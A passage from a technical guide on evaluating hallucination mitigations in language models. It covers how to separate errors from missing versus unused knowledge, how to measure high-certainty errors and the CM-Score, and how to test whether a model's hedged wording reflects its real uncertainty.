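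This addresses the worry that the methods had the labelling conditions built into them. But the labels also sort questions by how often the model gets them right. A question counts as a semantic illusion if the model has answered it correctly at least once, and as a confabulation if it never has. Any method that makes the model produce a fresh answer will therefore tend to do better on semantic illusions, even if the method is useless.

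For the median question labelled a semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the 30 rewordings correctly and Llama answered 13%. An unchanged model might correct a similar share of these errors on a rerun, which would account for about half of the apparent 29.5% success rate. This is a rough guess, because a rerun with the original wording may go better or worse than an average rewording. The team needs the rerun control from the section on before-and-after comparison, with a separate result for each kind of error.

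Rerunning the model should correct almost no confabulations. The 20% that outside knowledge corrected is therefore better evidence of a real effect than the 29.5% that uncertainty-based methods corrected on semantic illusions.

### One correct answer may be luck

A more serious problem is that a single correct answer is enough to count as knowledge. If a model has a probability p of guessing right on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is:

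1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the right answer on each try, it has a 65% chance of getting it at least once in ten tries and a 96% chance in thirty. Lucky guesses are most likely on questions with few plausible answers. A model with no information about the month in which a treaty was signed has a one in twelve chance of guessing it. If it guesses a random month for each of ten rewordings of the question, it has a 58% chance of being right at least once, and the test then counts its error as a failure to use knowledge it has.

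Real tries aren't fully independent, since a model often repeats the same wrong answer, but the risk of a lucky guess still grows with the number of tries. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) finds that the share of problems a model solves at least once rises predictably with the number of attempts. Stable labels don't protect against this, because each added rewording makes a lucky guess more likely.

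Grading errors can also make a model appear to know an answer it doesn't. If a judge model has a 3% chance of marking each wrong answer correct, independently of the others, it has a 26% chance of marking at least one of ten wrong answers correct. A person should therefore check the answer whenever a label depends on a single answer marked correct.

The medians of 17% and 13% mean that half of the semantic illusions were right on at most about five of 30 rewordings for Gemma and four for Llama. These right answers may not have been guesses. A model with no relevant knowledge would hardly ever name the right footballer out of thousands, so even one success in 30 suggests that it has learned something. But it may have learned only the player's country and decade, which makes a lucky guess much easier.

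Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded closely after the source text with more natural rewordings, and found no significant difference in how well models answered them. A model's answer to an individual question can still depend on the wording, but rewording may often help only because it gives the model another try.

### Grading knowledge by how often the model is right

An earlier scheme avoids a simple split between known and unknown. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen sample questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers generated with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

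The table shows the four grades. The last column gives the model's accuracy on separate test questions of each grade, after the researchers trained it to answer questions of this type.

| Grade | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer correct with all ten prompts | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer correct with some of the prompts | 23% | 67.6% |
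| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers correct | 36% | 1.8% |

Under Kim and colleagues' rule, an error on a maybe-known or weakly known fact would count as a semantic illusion if the model had also given one correct answer. But the model later answered 67.6% of the maybe-known questions correctly and only 14.1% of the weakly known ones, which was much closer to its accuracy on the unknown ones. For example, Scott McGrew's occupation, journalist, was a weakly known fact. The model's answers included "film director", "actor" and "musician" as well as "journalist", and it could easily have reached the right one by guessing common occupations.

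The very low accuracy on unknown facts suggests that 170 failed attempts at a question are good evidence that the model can't produce the answer. Using fewer than ten prompts made the "unknown" grade less reliable, because it then included more questions that the model answered correctly after training.

Training a model on missing facts can cause new errors on facts it could reliably produce before. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts and stopped early, it got 95.6% of the test questions about these "highly known" facts right. When they continued until it had memorized all the new facts, its accuracy on those questions fell to 55.8%.

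### Stricter rules

Some researchers require consistent success before they count a fact as known. Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each fact, collected eight answers to each question, and required more than half of the answers to every question to be correct. Two of the questions followed the direction of the source text ("Where did Oasis first play?") and two reversed it ("Which band first played at the Boardwalk?"). A model that guesses with a 10% chance of success on each answer would get five or more of eight right only about once in 2,300 attempts, even on a single question.

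*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the four grades from the table but keeps only highly known and unknown facts, which gives two clearly separate groups. In the PaLM data, however, this filter would discard the 40% of questions on which a better prompt or decoding method might make the most difference.

A strict rule also mislabels some knowledge as missing. If a model names the right person 30% of the time, out of thousands of candidates, it very probably contains some information about the answer. Yet it has only a 6% chance of passing a rule that requires at least five correct answers out of eight.

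A team can keep the advantages of rewording and still guard against luck by confirming each success.

1. Ask each question that the original model got wrong in ten rewordings, once each.
2. If every answer is wrong or a refusal, count the error as missing knowledge.
3. If any answer is correct, choose one of the successful wordings and ask it eight more times, with some randomness in decoding so that the answers can differ.
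4. If at least five of the eight new answers are correct, count the error as unused knowledge.
5. Otherwise, put the question in a third group, "sometimes correct", and report it separately.

The team needs the eight new answers because it chose the wording for its success, which may have been luck. This check takes little extra computation, since it applies only to questions with at least one correct answer. For 500 errors, the whole procedure takes at most 9,000 answers, most only a few words long. The third group will contain both lucky guesses and weak knowledge, so a method that helps there may do little more than give the model extra tries.

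### Knowledge that rarely comes out

The opposite mistake is to call knowledge missing when the model has it but never expresses it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and added the correct answer by hand when the sample didn't include it.

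They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct answer had the higher score. This is similar to how AUROC measures discrimination, but they calculated it separately for each question. The score came either from information visible outside the model, such as the probability of the answer, or from a probe that read the model's activations.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by probability put the correct one first in only three of eight pairs, while the probe ranked it first in all eight.

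On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best outside measure, from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. A rewording test might well label these errors as missing knowledge.

It's debatable whether this counts as knowledge, since recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. It is also hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but a real system can't add an answer it doesn't have.

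The result still matters for methods that change or read activations, because they may correct errors that no rewording can. Kim and colleagues found that methods acting during generation corrected a few confabulations. One of these methods, NoVo, ranks a list of candidate answers, so the correct answer may have come from the list. A team testing a method that ranks candidates should check that they come from the model and not from the answer key.

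### Larger models store more than they can recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, some much larger than those in the other studies. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model got more than half of eight answers right in at least one of these two tasks.

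By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without written reasoning, they failed the four-question test for a quarter to a third of them. The gap between storage and recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages. But it could recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

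Letting the models reason before answering is itself a way to reduce hallucinations, and Calderon and colleagues measured its effect separately for stored and unstored facts. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The facts don't have to be deduced step by step, so the researchers think reasoning mainly helps the models find what they have stored.

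The measure of storage is lenient because the introductory text, which averages more than 100 words, may narrow down the options enough for a good guess. The rewordings in Kim and colleagues' test, by contrast, must not add hints. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to train on heavily, so their near-complete storage doesn't mean that a model has stored a company's internal rules or the details of an obscure legal case. For general knowledge, though, a team working with a large model should expect many of the model's errors to involve facts it has stored but fails to use.

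### Reporting results for each kind of error

A gain in average accuracy doesn't show which questions improved. In Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 experiment, training on maybe-known facts instead of highly known ones raised overall accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points on maybe-known test questions but only from 0.6% to 1.0% on unknown ones. The training helped the model use what it had already learned but added almost no knowledge.

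Evaluators should also separate refusals of questions the model can't answer under any wording from refusals of questions it answers reliably under another wording. Both are better than a false answer, but in the second case a better prompt might have given the user a correct one.

Suppose the original model from the earlier sections makes 500 errors in 1,000 questions, of which 300 are labelled as unused-knowledge errors and 200 as missing-knowledge errors. For simplicity, this example leaves out the "sometimes correct" group. Method B corrects 155 of the 500 errors, as before, and so does Method C, which adds a search system. The first row shows how many errors the original model corrects on a rerun.

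| System | Unused-knowledge errors corrected (of 300) | Missing-knowledge errors corrected (of 200) | All errors corrected (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, rerun | 49 (16%) | 1 (0.5%) | 50 (10%) |
| Method B | 150 (50%) | 5 (2.5%) | 155 (31%) |
| Method C | 60 (20%) | 95 (47.5%) | 155 (31%) |

B and C look equally good in the last column, even though B corrects almost none of the missing-knowledge errors and C corrects nearly half of them. C corrects only 11 more unused-knowledge errors than the rerun does.

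The average also depends on the mix of questions. In a set about rarer facts, 100 of the 500 errors might be due to unused knowledge and 400 to missing knowledge. If each method still corrected the same share of each type of error, B would correct about 60 errors and C about 210.

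## Testing on errors the model makes with high certainty

A rule that makes a model abstain when it is unsure can't catch errors the model is sure about. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked a Mistral model who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. It answered "Scholastic Inc", the American publisher, every time. When they put a few friendly sentences about a school project before the question, it answered "J.K. Rowling", with a probability of 99%. Even a rule that rejects every answer with a probability below 98% would let this error through.

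A high-certainty error is a wrong answer for which the model's certainty, by some measure, is above a set threshold. A method can remove most of a model's errors and still miss nearly all of these, so a team should count them separately.

### Three measures of certainty

The simplest measure of certainty is the probability of the answer's first token, ignoring openings such as "The answer is". The second is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable first tokens. Suppose a model gives "KING" a probability of 55% and "KVOS" 40%. The first measure is 55% and the gap is 15 points. If "KVOS" had only 3%, the first measure would still be 55%, but the gap would be 52 points.

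The third measure is semantic entropy. The model answers the question about ten times with some randomness, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. If there are C groups with probabilities p₁ to p_C, the version used in the studies below is:

semantic entropy ≈ −(log p₁ + … + log p_C) / C

Low entropy means high certainty. If all the answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero. If they form two groups with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is about 0.72 bits.

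The first two measures use only the start of the answer. A model that gives similar probabilities to KING-TV and KVOS-TV can still be almost certain of the first token if that token is just "K". High-certainty errors tend to start with shorter tokens than other errors, and nobody has explained why. Ambiguous first tokens can't fully explain the pattern, because it also appears with semantic entropy, which covers the full answer but takes many more calls.

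### Errors on facts the model knows

A model may be certain of a wrong answer because it learned a false fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, from February 2025, excluded such cases by testing only questions the model could answer correctly. It used two prompts, the school project and a story about two students, and found that 10% to 40% of the errors these prompts caused were made with high certainty.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues extended this work in *HACK* (October 2025). To test a model's knowledge, they asked it each question six times, once at temperature zero and five times with some randomness. Each prompt began with three sample questions and answers. They counted a fact as known if all six answers exactly matched the answer key, and as missing if none did.

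The three base models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, could answer about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of those in Natural Questions. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell between the two groups. Typically, more than 90% of the labels stayed the same when the researchers changed the sample questions, the randomness, or the number or length of the answers. When they removed the sample questions entirely, about 80% did.

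They then asked the known questions again with new text before them. Some of it was plain ("Please help me with the next questions!"), some told the model to be accurate, and some imitated a persona such as a nervous grandmother. The story about two students was the most artificial, with deliberate spelling mistakes and a line saying that a bare pass was enough.

The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. The student story usually caused the most errors, but the others caused nearly as many. When instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

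Random sampling doesn't explain these errors, since the models answered at temperature zero both before and after the prompts changed. But the new prompts contained one sample question instead of three, which may account for some of the errors. A team that repeats the test should add a control with one sample question and no extra text.

Simhi and colleagues say a main limitation is that they induced the errors, because errors in normal use may have other causes. A team with a product could use the openings of real user requests instead. Two models also rarely made the same errors, even among questions that both could answer correctly, with an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

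### Steering as a check on the labels

Six answers are weak evidence of what knowledge a model contains, so Simhi and colleagues checked the labels independently with steering, which gives a model no new facts. If the labels are right, steering should correct unused-knowledge errors but few missing-knowledge errors.

They averaged the activations for correct and wrong answers separately, then added five times the difference between the two averages while the model was answering. They did this in 48 attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another. The table gives the range over three models and four kinds of prompt.

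| Question set | Unused-knowledge errors repaired | Missing-knowledge errors repaired | Correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13.4–21.2% | 4.7–7.5% | 95.5–99.5% |
| Natural Questions | 7.3–23.2% | 2.2–6.9% | 93.2–99.2% |

The gap appears in every combination, though it is sometimes small. For Gemma on Natural Questions with the student story, for example, steering repaired 7.3% of one kind of error and 4.9% of the other.

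This is decent evidence that the labels reflect a real difference, but it doesn't show that steering draws out stored knowledge. The model had already answered all the known questions correctly under another prompt, so anything that disturbs the new prompt's effect might bring back some of the correct answers. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much the direction matters.

Steering also repaired a few errors that were supposedly due to missing knowledge. One likely reason is that the model did know some of these answers, since six failures don't prove that it lacks a fact. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will fail all six attempts 74% of the time. Kim and colleagues' labels have the same weakness. Steering may also have moved the model from one guess to another that happened to be right.

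With at most about 200 test questions of each kind, a repair rate of 5% means no more than about ten repaired answers. A team can check these with the rewording test from the previous section. If the model answers correctly under several rewordings, the original label was probably wrong.

Steering works better here as a check than as a mitigation. Suppose Llama knows 10,000 facts like those in TriviaQA. At the rates in *HACK*, a realistic prompt would make it answer 521 of them wrong. Steering would correct about 82 of these errors, but applying it to every answer would also make about 287 correct answers wrong.

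### Where high certainty begins

All three measures give a continuous score, so a test needs a threshold above which certainty counts as high. *HACK* uses the threshold that minimizes the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of correct answers below it. Suppose 100 wrong and 100 correct answers have the following scores.

| Certainty | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 10 | 45 |
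| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 25 | 15 |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 10 |

A threshold of 0.9 gives 10 + 55 = 65 mistakes, 0.7 gives 25 + 25 = 50, and 0.5 gives 50 + 10 = 60. The best threshold is 0.7 because it gives the fewest mistakes, and with it 25 of the 100 errors count as high-certainty.

The share of errors that count as high-certainty depends heavily on the ratio of correct to wrong answers. In practice, correct answers to known questions far outnumber wrong ones. With 2,000 correct answers spread in the same way, a threshold of 0.7 would misclassify 525 answers, while accepting every answer would misclassify only 100. The rule would then set the threshold so low that every error counted as high-certainty. Simhi and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, which gives a stricter threshold and a smaller share of high-certainty errors.

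Even so, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were high-certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the share was 42% when certainty was measured by the gap between the top two tokens, but 20% when it was measured by semantic entropy. High-certainty errors occurred on a much smaller share of all known facts. For Mistral, combining the error rates with the high-certainty shares gives very roughly 0.5% to 4%.

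Fitting a new threshold for each model can also hide a difference between models. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of errors in the version trained to follow instructions had one of at least 0.9. A team should therefore report the share of errors above a few fixed levels, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, as well as the share above the fitted threshold.

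### Are they really errors, and are they a distinct kind?

If a model is sure of a correct answer that the key doesn't include, an automatic grader will record a high-certainty error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples of such errors, and in two of them the model's answer looks correct. One question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The key lists June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model answered Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. Another asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The key lists "biodiversity", but the model's answer, "species richness", is the standard term.

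Six examples chosen for illustration can't show how common this is. For the high-certainty tests, both studies used filters to discard 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, for instance when the answer contained a synonym of the reference. Such filters will often miss a second valid answer. In *HACK*, a manual check of 40 randomly chosen errors found one that was actually correct, which is compatible with a true rate of wrongly marked answers from about 0.4% to 13%. The rate could well be higher among high-certainty errors, because they include the correct answers that the model gave confidently but a faulty answer key marked wrong, so a person should read every error in this group.

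Simhi and colleagues also tested whether high-certainty errors were just noise in the certainty scores. They compared the errors that different prompts produced and measured overlap as the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, using first-token probability, high-certainty errors overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random groups of errors of the same size.

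So the same questions tend to produce high-certainty errors under different prompts. But a comparison in the appendix weakens the claim that these errors are special. For two of the prompts, the overlap was 35% among Mistral's most certain errors and 29% among an equally large group of its least certain ones. Certainty seems fairly stable for a given question at both ends of the scale. The overlap therefore isn't pure noise, but it doesn't show that high-certainty errors have a separate cause.

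### The CM-Score

*HACK* calls a high-certainty error on a known fact "certainty misalignment", or CM, and proposes a score for how well a method deals with such errors:

CM-Score = high-certainty errors on known facts that the method mitigates / all high-certainty errors on known facts

The strict version uses only errors for which all three certainty measures exceed their thresholds, while the flexible version includes any error for which at least one does.

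Simhi and colleagues applied both versions to three kinds of mitigation. The prompting methods asked the model to reflect on its answer or referred it to examples that didn't exist. The certainty-based methods made the model abstain when its repeated answers differed too much or had low probabilities. The third kind used a probe to decide when the model should abstain. They also trained a variant of the probe on data in which 65% of the examples were high-certainty errors.

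Averaged over six models, prompting had the lowest CM-Score, followed by the certainty-based methods and then the ordinary probe. The specially trained probe scored highest, 1% to 5% above existing methods. The ranking on ordinary measures was different. Certainty-based methods had high accuracy overall and on errors in general, but did much worse on high-certainty errors. Prompting's accuracy dropped the most on those errors, while the ordinary probe's dropped only slightly. A team that looked only at the ordinary measures could have picked a certainty-based method without noticing this weakness.

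Certainty-based methods do poorly partly because of how the test selects errors. If a team used the same measure and threshold both to select the errors and to decide when to abstain, the CM-Score would be exactly zero. The abstention methods in *HACK* used measures that were different from, but closely related to, those that selected the errors. *HACK*'s forerunner had already found that abstention based on certainty left many errors in place in all six models, and conceded that such methods should be expected to do poorly here. The results for prompting and probes are more informative, since neither uses the certainty scores directly.

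### When refusing counts as success

Like the error rate, the CM-Score can be improved by refusing to answer. *HACK* does not define exactly when an error counts as mitigated, even in its appendices, but the certainty-based methods and the probes work by abstaining, so an abstention must count as a success. A system that refuses every question therefore gets a perfect CM-Score of 1. Simhi and colleagues also report accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, and a CM-Score means little without that accuracy.

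Suppose a model knows 1,000 facts and, under an everyday prompt, gets 900 right and 100 wrong. As in the threshold example, 25 of the errors are high-certainty. The table compares two hypothetical mitigations with a system that refuses everything. The fifth column gives the CM-Score that the original model would get on average if it refused the same number of questions at random.

| System | Errors removed (of 100) | High-certainty errors removed (of 25) | CM-Score | Random refusals | Correct answers kept (of 900) |
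|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty threshold | 70 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 675 |
| Probe | 59 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 810 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The certainty threshold removes more errors in total than the probe, but it removes fewer high-certainty errors than random refusals would. Refusing 295 questions at random would remove about 7 of the 25 high-certainty errors, while the threshold removes only 5 with the same number of refusals because it refuses answers with low certainty. The probe removes 14 with only 149 refusals, and it keeps 135 more correct answers than the threshold.

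The CM-Score also counts corrections and refusals the same way. A prompting method that corrects 5 of the 25 errors scores 0.20, the same score as the certainty threshold in the table, but it gives users five correct answers they wouldn't otherwise have had. A team should report corrections separately from refusals.

The team should also choose the 25 errors from the original model's answers and keep that set fixed. If it measured certainty again after the mitigation, a method that merely lowered all the model's probabilities would appear to remove high-certainty errors. Since the CM-Score covers only the original model's errors, the team has to count new high-certainty errors separately.

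### How many questions this takes

High-certainty errors on known facts are rare, so a test needs many questions to find enough of them. Suppose a model knows the answers to 65% of the questions, a new prompt makes it get 5% of those wrong, and 20% of these errors are high-certainty. Then only 0.65% of the questions produce a high-certainty error, and finding 100 such errors takes about 15,000 questions. Simhi and colleagues started from 70,000 examples for this part of their study.

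In the forerunner, the number of errors on known facts ranged from 375 to 3,091 per combination of model, prompt and question set. If 10% of the smallest group were high-certainty, only about 38 errors would remain. Results from a set that small are very uncertain, as in the earlier example about medicines. The strict CM-Score leaves even fewer errors because all three measures have to agree. Distinguishing two mitigations that differ by 1% to 5%, like the two kinds of probe in *HACK*, requires a far larger set.

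The team can collect more errors from the same questions by using several prompts, but it must then cluster the errors by question. It can also skip the knowledge check and count every high-certainty error. It then can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, but that difference hardly matters to a user who receives a confident false answer.

### Larger and newer models

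The models in *HACK* date from 2024, and most are small. Simhi and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-27B and found that it was about as certain when wrong as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of model sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters in the Llama and Qwen families. They asked each question once at temperature zero and 15 times with some randomness, and called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They did not check whether a model knew the answer. In larger models, errors that varied between answers became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

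The table shows how well three kinds of detector separated each type of error from correct answers. It gives the range of AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
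| The same, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy performs at or below chance on self-consistent errors because some correct answers vary more than these errors do. As with the CM-Score, the definition makes this almost inevitable. The probe results are more informative. Probes also do worse on self-consistent errors, but they remain well above chance.

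Yona and colleagues cite confident hallucinations as a sign that even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe results suggest that some of this information is there, though too little for reliable detection. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one of two question sets and tested it on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

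A second model helps detect high-certainty errors because different models tend to make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B made the same self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made them. A team whose mitigation relies on the model's own confidence should therefore compare that mitigation with a simple check by a model from another family.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates and separately asked them for the two facts needed to choose correctly. GPT-5.2 gave both facts correctly in 2,546 cases but chose wrongly in 159 (6.25%). The models' stated confidence did not reliably separate right choices from wrong ones. This suggests that newer models also make errors when they can state the relevant facts, but the task requires combining two facts, whereas *HACK* requires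 only one.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models as graders of other models' answers. One of them, gpt-6-sol, made 69% of its errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. It was this confident in 88% of all its verdicts, so its high-confidence verdicts were wrong less often than the rest. Rejecting every verdict below 0.9 would remove 12% of its verdicts and 31% of its errors, but the other 69% of errors would remain.

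Neither study measures how often a current model is certain of a false answer to a simple factual question that it can also answer correctly. A team has to measure this for its own model. If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the team can ask each question 10 or 15 times and treat an error as high-certainty when all the answers agree.

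## Testing whether hedged wording reflects real uncertainty

Users see only a model's wording, not the probabilities or repeated answers that show how certain it is. A word like "possibly" may prompt them to check an answer that many would otherwise leave unchecked. A mitigation that adds hedges could therefore help users a great deal, or it could give them no information about the model's certainty.

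Under the narrow definition of hallucination, which counts only confident errors, the measured rate falls in both cases. Yona and colleagues defend this definition with the example of a well-calibrated model that is 60% confident in each of a group of answers. If the model can only answer or refuse, it must either give them all, including the 40% that are wrong, or withhold them all, including the 60% that are right. If it hedges them, users get the correct answers and know to be careful. Doctors similarly earn trust by distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

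The main objection to the narrow rate is that a model could bring it to zero by hedging everything. Yona and colleagues agree that such hedges are useless, and exempt an error only if the hedge reflects the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. Even then, a hedge is little help to someone who must act at once and has no way to check the answer. An evaluator can report both rates without settling this dispute by counting hedged and unhedged errors separately. A further test can show whether the model hedges the answers it is uncertain about.

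### Measuring faithful uncertainty

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a test of whether a model's hedged wording reflects real uncertainty. A model expresses its uncertainty faithfully if the doubt in an answer's wording matches how often the model would contradict that answer if asked again. Unlike calibration, which compares confidence with the truth, this test needs no answer key because it compares the wording with the model's own repeated answers.

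1. Ask the question once at temperature zero, and have a judge model pick out each claim in the answer.
2. Have the judge rate the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by its wording. A plain statement scores about 1 and "possibly" about 0.5.
3. Ask the same question 20 more times with some randomness. The model's confidence in the claim is the share of these answers that do not contradict it.
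4. Calculate faithfulness as 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|, and average this over the claims in the answer.
5. Sort the answers into ten equal confidence ranges, average the faithfulness within each range, and then average the ranges.

Suppose a model answers "It was KING-TV" and 8 of the 20 new answers name another station. The model's confidence is 0.6, so the plain statement has a faithfulness of 0.6. "It was probably KING-TV", with a decisiveness of 0.7, would have a faithfulness of 0.9.

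The last step, averaging the confidence ranges equally, is necessary because most answers often fall in one range. If 90 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the other ten have 0.15, a model that never hedges has an average faithfulness of 0.87, even though it gives no warning about the ten low-confidence answers. Weighting the two ranges equally lowers the average to 0.55. This weighted average is called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

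The test leaves out refusals because they contain no claim to rate. In the 2024 experiments, about 1% of replies were refusals under an ordinary prompt and 10% under a prompt that asked for hedges. If a mitigation makes a model refuse the questions it is least sure about, the test covers a different set of answers, so the team should compare the model with and without the mitigation on questions that both versions answered.

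The judge's ratings of decisiveness also need checking. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings from the original set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of common hedges, while ratings from its own set-up reached 0.67.

### Two models with the same errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Its answers to 60 of the questions are stable, with a confidence of 0.95, and 6 of these are wrong. Its answers to the other 40 are unstable, with a confidence of 0.45, and 24 are wrong. One mitigation adds "possibly" to every answer, and another adds it only to the 40 unstable ones.

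| Model | Correct answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Wrong answers unhedged | Plain average faithfulness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Hedges everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Hedges unstable answers | 16 | 24 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All three versions have an error rate of 30%. The selective version is more useful than the one that hedges everything, because a user who checks its 40 hedged answers finds 24 of the 30 errors, compared with about 12 from checking 40 answers at random. Counting only confident errors would still rank the version that hedges everything first, because it makes none.

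The table also shows a weakness of cMFG: hedging everything raises it from 0.70 to 0.75. Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. A model that never hedges does score 0.5 if its answers cover all ten confidence ranges, but by the same formula, a model that attaches a medium hedge to every answer scores 0.75, even though its wording is just as unrelated to its confidence.

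As a simple control, the team can shuffle the decisiveness ratings among the answers and recalculate cMFG. The selective version falls from 0.95 to about 0.72, while the version that hedges everything stays at 0.75. If a mitigation's score hardly changes after shuffling, its hedges carry almost no information about individual answers. The team can also treat decisiveness as a confidence score and draw an error-coverage curve, which shows how well the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones.

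### Prompting for better hedges

Without special instructions, none of the five GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study hedged, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped some a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known people and works. When the researchers added sample answers to that prompt, the score fell to 0.53. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge answers that varied.

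Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Even with the best of several simple prompts for each set, no model had an average score above 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across sets was between −0.22 and 0.23.

The MetaFaith method has another language model write a system prompt. The most effective kind of prompt describes the model as very good at sensing its own confidence and gives examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, this kind of prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's cMFG from 0.57 under a simple hedging prompt to 0.75, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Prompts with the hedging phrases but without that description reached about 0.69 and 0.67, respectively. Across the four models compared, the phrases alone account for roughly half to three-quarters of the gain.

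A model that hedges every answer to the same medium degree can also score 0.75. GPT-4o-mini may not have done this, but cMFG alone can't rule it out. A shuffled control would have helped.

### Training for better hedges

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues trained models on the models' own answers with hedges added. For each of 5,654 PopQA questions, they sampled ten answers and estimated the confidence in each from how often the others contradicted it. A second model then added a hedge to match, such as "possible" for a confidence of 0.4 to 0.55 or "very likely" for 0.8 to 0.9. The aim was to change the wording of the answers but not their content.

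On PopQA, this training raised the cMFG of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a prompt that asked for hedges. The trained model scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, neither of which was used in training. Its accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower than the original model's with an ordinary prompt, and 3.0 to 6.6 points lower than the original model's with the hedging prompt.

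More than half of the trained model's PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", the hedges for a confidence of 0.2 or less. One answer reads "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A user who asked who directed the film learns only who probably didn't. The accuracy figures don't capture this problem because the check counted any answer containing the right name as correct. If Woody Allen directed a film, "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would pass. Low consistency means that the model rarely repeats a name, which "my best guess is Woody Allen, but I'm very unsure" would express better.

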